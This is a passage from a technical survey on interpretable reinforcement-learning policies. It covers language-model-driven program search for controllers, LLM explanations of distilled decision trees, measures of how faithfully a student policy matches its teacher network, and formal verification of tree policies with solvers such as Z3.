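Policies that control more motors are also harder to fit with formulas. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which distils controllers for mobile networks, fits a separate formula for each action. *Multi-action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (Vacher and colleagues, 2026) describes MAPLE, an evolutionary method that also gives each action its own program. On simulated robots, MAPLE generally performed as well as a more elaborate evolutionary method while using a smaller model. Separate formulas are easier to find than one large one, but the reader still has to work out how they act together.

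For a robot like Acero and Li's, an additive model is probably the more practical student, since a person can plot each table and see how much it contributes to an action. However, the plots describe the student more reliably than they describe the network. The boosted ensembles and the additive models both copied the same teachers closely but relied on different inputs.

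## Having a language model write the policy

Genetic programming changes formulas at random, so most of its candidates are useless. A large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code, can propose more sensible changes. It can also write policies in a general-purpose language such as Python, so nobody has to design a policy language or a sketch first.

### The loop

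Most systems of this kind follow the same steps:

```
population = a few programs, from a person or from the model
repeat until the budget of model calls runs out:
    choose one or more of the better programs
    give the model the task description, these programs,
        their scores and a record of what they did
    run the program the model writes and measure its return
    add it to the population and drop the worst
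return the best program
```

The language model works only during the search. Afterwards the finished program runs by itself, as a tree would.

A language model rarely solves a hard task with a policy written in a single attempt. In *COvolve* (2026), a language model writes both the policies and a series of increasingly difficult environments for them. It consistently failed when it had to write policies for the hardest environments without first working through the easier ones. In *MEMENTO* (Sygkounas, 2026), one-shot programs solved neither a robot-arm task nor a household simulation, while programs evolved over many rounds did well. The best arm program later ran on a physical robot.

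### Showing the model what the program did

In *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) built MLES, which gives the language model a picture of each program's behaviour as well as its score, because a score can show that a lander crashed but not why. For LunarLander, the picture overlays several moments of the descent. For Car Racing, where the agent steers from images, it shows the car's path on a map of the track.

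MLES keeps 16 programs and prompts the model for one of four things: a program unlike the selected ones, a program that builds on an idea they share, a fix for weaknesses visible in the picture, or better constants. The model also summarizes each program's idea in a sentence, which goes into later prompts. Without these summaries, scores fell by 5% on LunarLander and 10% on Car Racing.

Each run made 2,000 requests to GPT-4o-mini, which cost about $0.42 for Car Racing. PPO and a deep Q-network (DQN) trained on the same number of episodes, 10,000 for LunarLander and 8,000 for Car Racing. EoH is the same kind of search without pictures. The LunarLander score combines return, fuel use and the share of successful landings, and a score above 1 means every landing succeeded. The Car Racing score is the percentage of the track covered.

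| Policy | LunarLander: training | LunarLander: test | Car Racing: training | Car Racing: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written starting program | 0.63 | 0.65 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| DQN | 1.02 | 0.51 | 79.8 | 71.7 |
| PPO | 1.03 | 0.85 | 99.2 | 94.5 |
| EoH | 1.05 | 0.78 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| MLES | 1.09 | 0.82 | 98.1 | 96.4 |

MLES and PPO performed about equally well on the test cases. The comparison gives MLES a slight advantage because it selected its programs by these scores, while PPO trained its networks on the games' standard rewards.

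When Hu and colleagues removed both requests that use pictures, the LunarLander score fell to 0.63, which was no improvement on the starting program. But those were also the only requests to repair or retune a program, so the drop may not be due to losing the pictures. EoH, which makes similar requests without pictures, reached 1.05. The pictures helped most in Car Racing. One EoH program there covered the whole track but swung far off the road on the last bend, an error that is obvious in a picture but that the score did not penalize.

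The results also depend on the language model. Without the starting program, GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.67 on LunarLander. The newer GPT-5-mini reached 1.01, and in Car Racing it completed every training track.

### Describing failures in words

In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of prompting GPT-4o on LunarLander. FunSearch shows programs to the model from worse to better and asks it to continue the trend. EoH uses several kinds of request. EvoEngineer adds episode statistics, a description of how landings failed, and hints about the task.

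| Method | Model calls | Average return | Episodes with a return of 200 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | about 45 | 9 | 22% |
| EoH | about 45 | 6 | 16% |
| EvoEngineer | about 45 | 67 | 40% |
| EvoEngineer, longer search | about 200 | 144 | 70% |
| PPO | none | 214 | 60% |

The longer search and PPO both used about a million simulator steps. The evidence for the program's higher success rate, which Guo and colleagues emphasize, is weak. Their search scored each program on ten episodes, and if the success rates also come from ten episodes, the program landed successfully only one more time than PPO. The figures for the longer search also appear to describe only the best program it found, whereas the other language-model results are averages over five runs. Other readable policies have done better on LunarLander, including Orfanos's distilled tree, which averaged 246.8.

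The program is easy to follow, though. It has 59 lines and divides the descent into three phases. Above a height of 0.6, it fires the main engine if the lander is falling faster than 1.0. The limit drops to 0.5 between heights of 0.6 and 0.2, and to 0.2 below that. An engineer who wants a gentler landing can lower the last limit.

### Programs that play against each other

In a two-player game, a program that beats one opponent may lose to the next. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolicyEvolve*, therefore keep a pool of strong programs as opponents. They rank the pool by Elo rating, a system familiar from chess, in which the expected score of player A against player B is

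$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A program rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.76, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

The language model receives the three highest-rated programs and writes a new one, which plays against opponents from the pool. A separate request produces a list of weaknesses and fixes based on the match records, and the model then revises the program. The program joins the pool only once its win rate exceeds 60%.

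Lv and colleagues tested PolicyEvolve on a wrestling game in which two balls try to push each other out of a ring without running out of energy. After 20 rounds, the newest program won every match against a random player and against programs from three simpler prompting methods. The strongest of those programs was trained only against the random player, so PolicyEvolve's advantage may come partly from training against tougher opponents. The study did not compare PolicyEvolve with a neural policy.

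In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give the language model the other player's source code so that it can write a direct response.

### Starting a search in a fixed policy language

A language model can also supply the starting point for a conventional program search. In Karel, the grid-robot language that LEAPS uses, the best method had been hill climbing, which makes small changes to a program and keeps those that raise the return. Hill climbing needs tens of millions of program runs because it starts from random guesses. *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024) introduced LLM-GS to reduce the number of runs.

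Language models make mistakes when they write policies in a small language they have rarely seen. According to Lv and colleagues, LLM-GS therefore asks the model for Python first and converts the result into that language. It then improves the programs with a version of hill climbing. The final policy uses only the small language's few operations, which makes it easier to analyse than arbitrary Python.

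### Results with newer models

In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 lists of the objects on screen in six Atari games. The model wrote a program to play each game and revised it after each of up to 20 episodes. The programs beat PPO on all six games when PPO trained for 100,000 steps, and on three when it trained for 20 million. These results use the best single episode of each run, which is a generous measure.

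In *Pong*, an early program moved the paddle to the ball's current height, arrived late and scored −8. The model then changed the target to

$$\text{height of the ball} + 5 \times \text{its vertical velocity}$$

and halved the distance from the target at which the paddle stops. The next episode scored +18, after seven model calls and 25,312 steps in total. Most revisions went less well. Across all the Atari runs, 72% of episodes scored below the best program found so far, so the search has to save its best program.

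For simulated robots, the model (here Claude Opus 4.8) writes a list of useful quantities, such as body posture or a repeating rhythm, and a random search fits the weights that turn these quantities into motor commands. HalfCheetah ran 213 metres in an episode. Hopper received a reward of 1,155 despite moving only 1.5 metres, because its reward includes a bonus for staying upright.

Gallego (2026), in *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax*, used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on a much longer task, a survival game with nine floors and up to 100,000 actions per episode. With only whole-episode results as feedback, the program reached the last floor in 0.29% of test worlds. With more detailed feedback, this rose to 50.49%, and the models generated 11.8 million tokens (word fragments) of output.

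Much of the improvement came from restarting the game from saved states. The old and new programs continue from the same state and are compared by how often each reaches the last floor. Counting only whether a program completes its next step can be misleading. For example, one way of fetching food might succeed 90% of the time but leave the agent so weak that it then reaches the last floor only 20% of the time, for an overall success rate of 18%. A method that succeeds 80% of the time and leaves the agent with a 50% chance of reaching the last floor is better, with an overall rate of 40%.

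### A replacement without a teacher

None of these programs copies a neural network. Like trees trained on reward alone, they can replace a network but don't explain one.

The same loop could distil a network if it scored programs by how closely their actions matched the network's instead of by return. Hu and colleagues left distillation out of their comparison, partly because it needs a trained teacher first, which makes the computing budgets hard to equalize. Their results therefore don't show whether a language model writes better small policies than distillation produces.

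### Recalled solutions, wrong comments and long programs

LunarLander is a popular teaching example, and the source code of its library, OpenAI Gym, includes a hand-written controller for it. MLES's starting program uses the same formulas as this controller. MLES's best program changes most of the constants and adds a term for the square of the vertical speed, but otherwise has nearly the same structure. A model given no starting program may also have memorized the controller from its training data. Good results on LunarLander are therefore weak evidence that the method would work on an unfamiliar machine, and Guo and colleagues warn that performance could drop on unfamiliar tasks. In Craftax, the agents could read the game's source code while they worked, although the finished program had no access to hidden information.

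Comments in the code can also be wrong. Twenty graduate students in computer science reported that they understood MLES's programs and found the comments especially helpful. But in the best Car Racing program, a comment describes a "gradual increase" of the throttle on straights, while the code sets the throttle to zero at every step and then adds 0.05, so at normal speeds it stays at 0.05. In the best LunarLander program, a comment next to action 1 mentions the right engine, but the program's own documentation defines action 1 as the left engine.

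Other comments may describe a change from an earlier version the reader never sees. In the LunarLander program, a comment describes the side engines as having "increased sensitivity". Yet when the lander is upright, centred and not drifting sideways, it has to spin 2.5 times as fast as under the starting program before a side engine fires. Readers should check such comments by running the code on a few states.

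Programs can also become too long to read. The strategy part of the Craftax policy has 149 rules and 152 helper definitions, and it relies on further code for maps, navigation and crafting. PolicyEvolve's program was the longest of the five in its comparison. MLES's Car Racing program includes code to detect grass and kerbs but never uses the results. Guo and colleagues write that a longer search shortened their program from 80 lines to 59, but their table gives 30 to 50 lines for the shorter search, so the program may have grown. These searches select programs by performance alone. A penalty for each line, like the one for each node in symbolic regression, would discourage unnecessary code.

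### Putting a distilled tree into words

Language models can also describe a student distilled from an existing policy. In *Understanding Your Agent*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) first train a tree with DAgger. To explain an action, they write out the tests along the tree's path for the current state as text and ask GPT-4 why the agent acted as it did.

They tested this on a simulated rescue mission with 20 rooms, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents followed known strategies, so the researchers could check the explanations against them. One strategy was to visit every room before clearing any rubble, and another was to clear rubble as soon as it was found.

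When the prompt included the tree's path, 0% to 15% of explanations contained false statements, depending on the situation. With no information about the agent's behaviour, 12% to 60% did. GPT-4 tended to assume that the engineer would clear rubble immediately. When the prompt contained only samples of the agent's behaviour, or no information about it, GPT-4 never identified an agent that was exploring first in states that fitted both strategies. With the path, it identified the strategy 90% of the time.

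The explanations were less reliable about details. When an exploring agent was some distance from its goal, GPT-4 named the strategy correctly in 90% of cases but the specific goal in only 25%. The path also covers only the current decision. When an agent that cleared rubble immediately was about to reach its goal, GPT-4 predicted its next action correctly in 40% of cases when given the path and in 75% when given samples of the agent's behaviour instead.

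In a later study, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 29 people predicted the agent's next action. They did better with GPT-4's explanations than with no explanation or with the path written out by a template, but they could not reliably tell which explanations contained false statements. Showing the path next to the explanation would at least let a careful reader check the explanation against it.

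Even a correct description of the path may be wrong about the original policy, because the tree only approximates it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the tree is not guaranteed to match the agent's actual decision process. Their test agents followed hand-written rules, which a tree can probably copy more easily than a neural network's behaviour, so the error rates could be higher for a network.

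## Checking whether the student acts as the network does

Action agreement is the usual measure of whether a student acts as its network does, but the result depends heavily on which states researchers count.

### Agreement, parity and the choice of states

If π is the teacher, π̂ the student and μ the distribution of states, action agreement is

$$A_\mu = \Pr_{s\sim\mu}\big[\hat\pi(s)=\pi(s)\big]$$

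To estimate it, an engineer draws a few thousand states from μ, queries both policies in each and counts the matches. For return parity, let G be a policy's expected return. The student has parity when

$$|G(\hat\pi)-G(\pi)|\le\delta$$

for a margin δ fixed in advance, such as 10 points out of 500 in cart-pole. Many papers report the ratio of the two returns instead, which is misleading when returns are negative. A pendulum controller that earns −300 has a ratio of 2 to a teacher that earns −150, but it is much worse.

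An agreement figure can't be interpreted without knowing μ, the distribution of states over which it is measured. In the example of the robot crossing a small grid with mud and a pit, the teacher goes right, up, right, up, and the student's rule is "right if x < 2, otherwise up". They agree in six of the seven squares across the whole grid (86%), in three of the four squares where the teacher acts (75%), and in one of the two squares where the student acts before it falls into the pit (50%).

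An auditor who wants to know what the network does in normal use needs to compare it with the student on states the network visits. Comparing them on states the student visits shows what happens once the student has started to drift. An even grid over the state space includes emergencies, but also many states that never occur. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* used such a grid for cart-pole, with ten values for each of the four inputs, or 10,000 states. The grid extends to 2.4 from the centre, whereas episodes start with the cart within 0.05 of it. The researchers think this may be why the soft trees' agreement with the network on the grid had no obvious relation to their return.

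*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), a paper on surrogates for classifiers, defines fidelity over a particular distribution, which can differ from the one used to fit the surrogate.

Test states should also come from episodes that weren't used for training. For its car-racing trees, *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* recorded ten episodes per track, all from the same starting point, and held back a random tenth of the frames for testing. Successive frames look almost the same, so most of the test frames had near-copies in the training data. Near-perfect agreement on them shows that a tree has learned that track, but is little evidence of how it would drive on another.

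### Agreeing in ten states out of eleven and earning nothing

Bastani and colleagues designed an example in which ranking two students by agreement puts them in the wrong order. An agent starts in the middle cell of a corridor, with ten cells on each side, and has 33 steps. The reward for reaching the far right end is 33 − α, which is 32.5 if α is 0.5. The ninth cell to the left has a hatch, and the reward for going down through it is 33. The tenth cell to the left is a dead end with no reward.

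The teacher walks left to the hatch and goes down. It would also turn back from anywhere on the right except the last cell, because 33 steps leave enough time to reach the hatch. One student always goes left and another always goes right:

| Student | Agreement on its own path | Return | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 10 of 11 states | 0 | 33 |
| Always right | 1 of 11 states | 32.5 | 0.5 |

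The student that always goes left makes one mistake, walking past the hatch. The one that always goes right agrees with the teacher only in the last cell, where there is no other way to go. The contrast is sharper in a longer corridor with 100 cells on each side, where the student that always goes left agrees with the teacher in 100 of 101 states and still earns no reward.

The last column is the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a), the return lost by taking the student's action once and then letting the teacher continue. Walking past the hatch loses all 33. The other student loses nothing on its first nine moves, because the teacher could still turn round and collect 33. Its tenth move loses 0.5. Over the student's own path, these losses always add up to the difference in return between teacher and student (see the section on VIPER).

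Value loss is therefore a good measure of whether a student can replace its teacher, but it doesn't measure how similarly the two act. The student that walks the opposite way from its teacher still gets an almost perfect score. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same objection to VIPER's kind of loss, which has no explicit term for fidelity to the original policy.

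If the teacher has no reliable Q-function, the engineer can estimate action values by simulation. Starting from a saved state, the engineer takes the student's action once, lets the teacher finish the episode, and compares the result with an episode that the teacher plays throughout from the same state. In a random environment, the engineer needs to repeat this comparison many times for each state.

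A related measure compares the two policies' returns from the same starting states. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* did this for MountainCar from 400 starting states and computed

$$\frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s}\big(V^{\pi}(s)-V^{\hat\pi}(s)\big)^2}}{\max_s |V^{\hat\pi}(s)|}$$

where *m* is the number of starting states. This error rose slightly as the ordinary trees got deeper, although their agreement with the teacher kept improving. The researchers concluded that agreement predicted performance better in this task. One possible reason is that the squared difference counts a student's improvements on the teacher as errors, and the deeper trees matched or slightly beat the network.

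### Small error rates in long episodes

Agreement of 98% sounds close to perfect, but a 200-step episode gives the student 200 chances to differ. If disagreements are independent, the share of episodes without any is

$$0.98^{200} \approx 0.018$$

or less than 2%. The average episode has four disagreements. For half of all episodes to have none, agreement would have to be about 99.65%.

Real disagreements tend to cluster, because successive states are similar. If they came in runs of four, an episode would have one run on average, and about 37% of episodes would have none. The calculation also assumes that agreement stays at 98% after the student has left the teacher's usual path, which is optimistic.

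A study of simulated drones shows how little a high agreement figure guarantees by itself. In Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, five drones search a grid for three targets in episodes of up to 200 steps. The trees agreed with the networks on 97.9% of held-out examples. In the worst case, every disagreement leads to an accident, so the network's accident probability can exceed the tree's by the number of steps times the error rate:

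$$200 \times 0.021 = 4.2$$

Since a probability can't exceed 1, this bound is useless, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. They therefore ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes. The networks' collision rate was 0.2%, compared with 0.3% in the model of the trees. The chance of capturing all three targets differed more, at 48.2% for the networks and 43.8% for the trees.

They explain this by where the disagreements occurred: 68% were in crowded areas and only 7% were within two cells of another drone. But the 7% has to be compared with how common such encounters are. If they made up 1% of all states, the trees would disagree with the network in about 15% of them, seven times the average rate. The disagreement rate within each kind of state is more informative than the share of all disagreements that occur there.

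### Students that outscore their teachers

*ReShap* compared two students of the same deep Q-network on LunarLander:

| Student | Agreement | Share of the teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The tree agreed with the network more often than the logistic regression did, but it earned less than half the network's return, while the logistic regression earned nearly twice that return. A linear regression earned −1,471.0% of the network's return. Percentages this extreme suggest that the network's return was small. If the network averaged 60, for example, the logistic regression averaged 119, still well short of the landing threshold of 200.

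*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, found similar mismatches in Atari games. A logistic regression for *Ms. Pac-Man* agreed with its teacher 82.9% of the time but performed poorly. A tree for *Road Runner* agreed only 54.7% of the time but outscored its teacher.

Two deterministic policies that always choose the same action earn the same return under the same conditions. A student that reliably earns more than its teacher must therefore choose differently in some states where the choice affects the return. A few disagreements may account for the whole gain, so the return doesn't show how many there are. An auditor would want to know about these states because the network makes serious mistakes there that the student avoids. If the network crashes where a tree lands safely, for example, reading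 the tree won't explain the crash.

*ReShap* concludes that return should be the primary measure and agreement with the network a secondary one. That order suits a student meant to replace the network, but not one meant to explain it.

### When agreement is easy to get

One of *ReShap*'s *Ms. Pac-Man* teachers took action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, and one of its *Road Runner* teachers took action 4 in all 278,159. The tree distilled from each teacher is a single leaf. It agrees perfectly with its teacher, but so would any student that always outputs that teacher's action.

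Less extreme cases are harder to spot. Suppose a teacher does nothing in 90% of states and fires an engine in the rest. A student that never fires the engine has 90% agreement. A useful correction is

$$\frac{A - b}{1 - b}$$

where *b* is the share of the teacher's most common action. A student with 92% agreement then scores only 0.2. Reporting agreement separately for each of the teacher's actions would show the same problem directly.

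Two policies can also agree because both are good. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, illustrate this with classifiers. If one is right 75% of the time and another 95%, they must agree on at least 70% of examples, even if they are unrelated. As a control, Stanton and colleagues trained a second student in the same way on an independently trained teacher, then measured its agreement with the original teacher. It often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as the student trained to copy that teacher did.

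The same control would work for policies. An engineer could train the network again from a different random start, distil the new network into a control tree, and measure how often that tree agrees with the original network. If the original tree agrees with the original network in 94% of states and the control tree does in 93%, most of what the original tree contains is common to good policies for the task, and little is specific to this network.

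### How closely students usually match

Stanton and colleagues also found that a student can fail to match its teacher even when a perfect match is possible. They distilled an image classifier into a second network of the same design. Agreement on test images stayed below 80%, even after they added many artificial images to the training data. Agreement exceeded 99% only in a very simple case, a small network for handwritten digits.

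The students didn't fully match their teachers on the training images either. In one experiment, training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised agreement on those images only from 79% to 83%. Students whose initial weights were close enough to the teacher's final weights reached nearly 100% agreement, so a closely matching solution existed, and the main obstacle was that gradient descent did not find it.

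This explanation applies more to soft trees and small networks than to CART. A CART tree without a size limit can reproduce every recorded action, as long as identical inputs never have different labels. It can still choose different actions from the network in new states, and a small tree is also too limited to represent the network's policy fully. Agreement has to be measured on new data for both large and small trees.

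Studies outside reinforcement learning also show no consistent relation between agreement and performance. Stanton and colleagues found that closer agreement could lower the student's accuracy when teacher and student had the same design. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), students that agreed more with their teachers gained more from distillation, especially when data were scarce, although agreement never reached 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak relation between agreement and performance in language models, and a negative one on two sets of arithmetic problems.

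### Continuous actions

When the action is a force, student and teacher almost never choose exactly the same number, so researchers measure the size of the difference. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use the mean squared error, scaled to the range of the outputs so that they can compare tasks. Another common measure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_s \big(\pi(s)-\hat\pi(s)\big)^2}{\sum_s \big(\pi(s)-\bar\pi\big)^2}$$

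where π̄ is the teacher's average action. A perfect copy scores 1, and a student that always outputs the average scores 0.

*DreamTest* (2026) uses this measure for a model that predicts an agent's actions, so that engineers can find likely failures before running a full simulation. The model scored 0.82 on a parking task, 0.79 on a humanoid robot and 0.64 on a car that steers by camera. A score of 0.82 means the typical error was about 42% of the normal variation in the agent's actions. The predictions were accurate enough to rank risky test cases, but a controller with errors of that size might not keep a robot upright.

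An average over recorded states also ignores the order of the actions. Suppose the teacher applies a steady force of 0.1. A student that always applies 0.2 has an error of 0.1 at every step, and so does one that alternates between 0 and 0.2, but only the second shakes the machine. The cart-pole tree of Al-Tamari and Kadour, which switched rapidly between forces when in control, closely followed the network's forces on the same recorded states. The average change from one step to the next,

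$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} |a_t - a_{t-1}|$$

shows the problem if an engineer calculates it for both policies while each is in control.

### Comparing where the two policies go

An engineer can also compare the states that student and teacher visit, most simply by measuring the distance between their paths at each step. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) points out that if the student acts differently early on, the teacher's recording no longer shows what the teacher would do in the student's situation. When the teacher is a network in a simulator, the engineer can run it from the student's current state.

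Another way is to ignore the order and compare the share of time each policy spends in each combination of state and action. The total variation distance *d* is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares, so it runs from 0 to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average rewards per step differ by at most *d*. With a distance of 0.02, returns over 500 steps therefore differ by at most 10. *Provably Efficient Third-Person Imitation from Offline Observation* (2020) notes that a guarantee of this kind holds for any bounded reward function, so it would still apply if someone later judged the policies by a different standard, such as fuel use.

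In a continuous state space, nobody can list every state's share of a policy's visits. *DCUR* (2021), a study of students that learn from a teacher's recorded data, trains a classifier to tell which of the two policies a state came from, using up to 50,000 states from each. If the classifier is always right on new examples, the policies visit entirely different states. With equal numbers from each policy, the best possible accuracy is (1 + d)/2, where d is the distance between the two distributions of states. An accuracy of 60% therefore implies a distance of at least 0.2, apart from sampling error. An accuracy of 50% is weaker evidence that the distributions match, since a better classifier might still find a difference.

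The classifier should receive actions as well as states, unlike the one in *DCUR*. With states alone, it could not distinguish between two robots that patrol a ring of cells in opposite directions, because they visit every cell equally often even though they never take the same action.

### Testing on perturbed states

An engineer can test how far the match extends beyond the teacher's usual states by adding noise to recorded states and measuring agreement at several noise levels. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues generate training data similarly, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to inputs scaled from 0 to 1 and leaving yes-or-no inputs unchanged. A fair test must use newly drawn noise rather than reuse the noise from training.

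Some perturbed states are physically impossible. In LunarLander, noise could put the craft high above the ground while a leg sensor still registers contact, and the network's action there has no practical meaning. A safer method is to interrupt the network with a few random actions and compare the two policies in the states that follow, which the system can reach.

### What to report

A paper or an engineering team can cover most of these points as follows:

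1. Say whether the student will replace the network or explain it, and fix the margin for return parity before testing.
2. Run both policies on fresh episodes. Give their returns in the task's own units, with the spread, next to the return of a random policy.
3. Give agreement on the teacher's states, the student's states and perturbed states, and describe how each set was collected.
4. Next to these figures, give the share of the teacher's most common action and, if possible, the agreement of a control student distilled from another network.
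5. Estimate how much return each disagreement costs, and list the most expensive ones.
6. For continuous actions, give the scaled error and the average change between steps.
7. Calculate error bars by resampling whole episodes. For 98% agreement on 20,000 states, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, but it treats neighbouring states as independent, so the true uncertainty is usually larger.

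## Proving properties of the student

Test episodes can miss rare failures. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) used VIPER to train decision trees for cart-pole. One tree had a near-maximal return but failed before step 200 from 12 of 100 million random starting states. A thousand test episodes would almost certainly have missed these failures. A proof covers every starting state, and small trees and programs are simple enough for software to attempt such a proof.

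### From a tree to a set of constraints

Consider a cart-pole tree with three nodes, one test and two leaves. It pushes right if the angle is above zero and left otherwise. The tests on the path to a leaf are inequalities that define the leaf's region, and the action is the same throughout that region. Near upright, with the standard masses and a time step of 0.02 seconds, the angle θ and angular velocity ω change approximately as follows:

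$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + 0.02\,\omega_t, \qquad \omega_{t+1} = \omega_t + 0.32\,\theta_t - 0.29\,u_t$$

Here *u* is 1 for a push to the right and −1 for a push to the left. To check the tree for *T* steps, an engineer gives a solver these constraints:

```
start:       angle and angular velocity between -0.05 and 0.05
right leaf:  if angle > 0 at step t,   then u = 1
left leaf:   if angle <= 0 at step t,  then u = -1
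motion:      the two formulas above, for every step
failure:     angle above 0.21 or below -0.21 at some step up to T
```

The solver looks for numbers that satisfy all the constraints. If it finds some, they describe an episode in which the pole falls. If it proves there are none, the tree is safe for *T* steps. Z3, a widely used solver, handles inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "if". In effect, it guesses a leaf for each step, so that only linear inequalities remain, and tries another guess if they contradict each other. There are 2^T sequences of leaves, but the solver can discard most of them early. For example, if the pole leans well to the left and is still turning left, the next step can't use the right leaf.

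There is no solution for ten steps, which proves the tree safe for that long, but this is only a fifth of a second. There is a solution for 27 steps, in which the pole starts at an angle of 0.05 with an angular velocity of 0.05, and the tree swings it to 0.14 on the left and then to 0.22 on the right, past the limit. The tree does not use the angular velocity, so it keeps pushing too long.

### Properties of the policy alone

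Some properties can be checked without a model of the environment because they don't depend on how it responds. One is *robustness*. A policy is ε-robust in a state if changing each input by at most ε never changes its action. For a tree, a program can calculate the smallest change that would move the state into the region of each leaf with a different action. The smallest of these distances is the policy's robustness in that state. In the tree above, a state with an angle of 0.03 has a robustness of 0.03.

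Bastani and colleagues calculated the robustness of their 769-node *Pong* tree in five random states. Each calculation took under 2.9 seconds, and the results ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. They also tested a neural network with the same seven inputs, using Reluplex, a leading network verifier at the time. Four states took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and the fifth had no answer after an hour. The tree's results were also far more precise. The tree's teacher was a different network that plays from images, so the experiment compares how hard the two kinds of policy are to check but doesn't show whether the tree inherited its teacher's robustness. Robustness also doesn't imply that the action is good.

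Verma and colleagues proved bounds on the actions of their racing programs. If the engine speed is between 0 and 1 and the car is on the track, the accelerator program's output lies between −54.53 and 53.03. They acknowledge that these bounds are of little use in the racing simulator, because it already cuts actions off at fixed limits.

They also prove a bound on smoothness. If the engine speed has changed by less than 0.006 in total over the last few readings, the accelerator output changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. The program is short enough that a reader can roughly check this by hand. The term for rapid changes contributes at most 48.79 × 0.006, or 0.29, the term for the current error contributes 0.02, and switching the target speed between 0.40 and 0.44 contributes 0.16. The total is just under 0.48. For steering, the corresponding limit is 0.11. The teacher network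 was too large for the verifiers of 2018. None of these proofs shows that the car stays on the track, because that depends on how the car responds.

### A perfect player with a flaw

Safety depends on both the policy and the environment, so proving it requires a model of how states change. Bastani and colleagues had no such model for Atari *Pong*, so they wrote a simpler game in which a wall replaces the opponent. The ball bounces without losing speed, and the player loses if the paddle at the bottom misses it. A tree with 31 nodes played this game perfectly in tests.

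A game can go on forever, but a solver can only check a limited number of steps. The goal is therefore to prove that whenever the ball starts in the top half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps, the longest it can take to travel down and back up at the lowest allowed speed. Since each return is a new start in the top half, the same proof would apply again, and the player would never lose.

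Z3 instead found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues examined this case and found two repairs. One added a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in the region where the tree had failed. The other lengthened the paddle by one unit and left the tree unchanged. With either repair, Z3 proved that the player never loses, and every check took less than five seconds. The original network did not make this mistake, but they had no way of knowing whether it made others.

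### How long a cart-pole proof lasts

For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues checked a three-node tree that keeps the pole up while moving the cart to the right. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up for ten steps. They used linear formulas for the motion, like those above, so the proof applies to an approximation of the task.

König and colleagues checked the policy for 200 steps, using the full equations. Their method tracks a box of states instead of searching for a single bad episode. In the three-node example, the method splits the starting box at an angle of zero because the tree acts differently on each side. After one push to the right, the right half has angles from −0.001 to 0.051 and angular velocities from −0.34 to −0.224. These angles fall on both sides of zero, so the method splits the box again. If no box ever reaches a failure state, the policy is safe.

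The boxes also contain states that can't occur. For example, an angle of 0.051 requires the pole to have started with the highest angular velocity, so it can't occur together with a new velocity of −0.34. An "unsafe" verdict may therefore be a false alarm, although a "safe" verdict is still a proof. To check for false alarms, the researchers looked for real failures.

Of 21 trees trained with VIPER, with leaf limits from 2 to 128, none was proved safe for 200 steps, and 20 had real failures among 100 million sampled starts. All three trees that averaged at least 490 passed the ten-step check, although at least two of them were among the 20 that failed. The ten-step check is therefore far too short to show that a cart-pole policy works.

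A failed proof can help improve the tree. König and colleagues trace each failure back ten steps and start half of new training episodes from there. They applied this method to trees trained directly on reward, but it works for any axis-aligned tree. On cart-pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 64 to at least 93, while the average return fell from 496 to 423. No tree was proved safe for all 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory as the boxes multiplied.

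In 53 of 60 MountainCar runs, the method produced a tree that was proved to reach the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. The same procedure without the counterexamples succeeded in 46 runs. Much of the improvement therefore came from simply training and checking again.

### Balancing without settling

*Stability* is a stricter requirement than staying up. A stable controller brings the system back to its goal state and keeps it there. The usual proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which resembles a measure of energy. V must be zero at the goal, positive everywhere else nearby, and always decreasing as the system moves:

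$$V(0)=0, \qquad V(s)>0, \qquad \dot V(s)<0 \quad \text{for } s \neq 0$$

Bastani and colleagues tried to prove stability for a decision tree that earned a perfect return on cart-pole, and found that neither the tree nor its teacher network was stable. Both could only push the cart left or right with full force, so they had to keep pushing even when the pole was upright, and the reward did not require them to stop.

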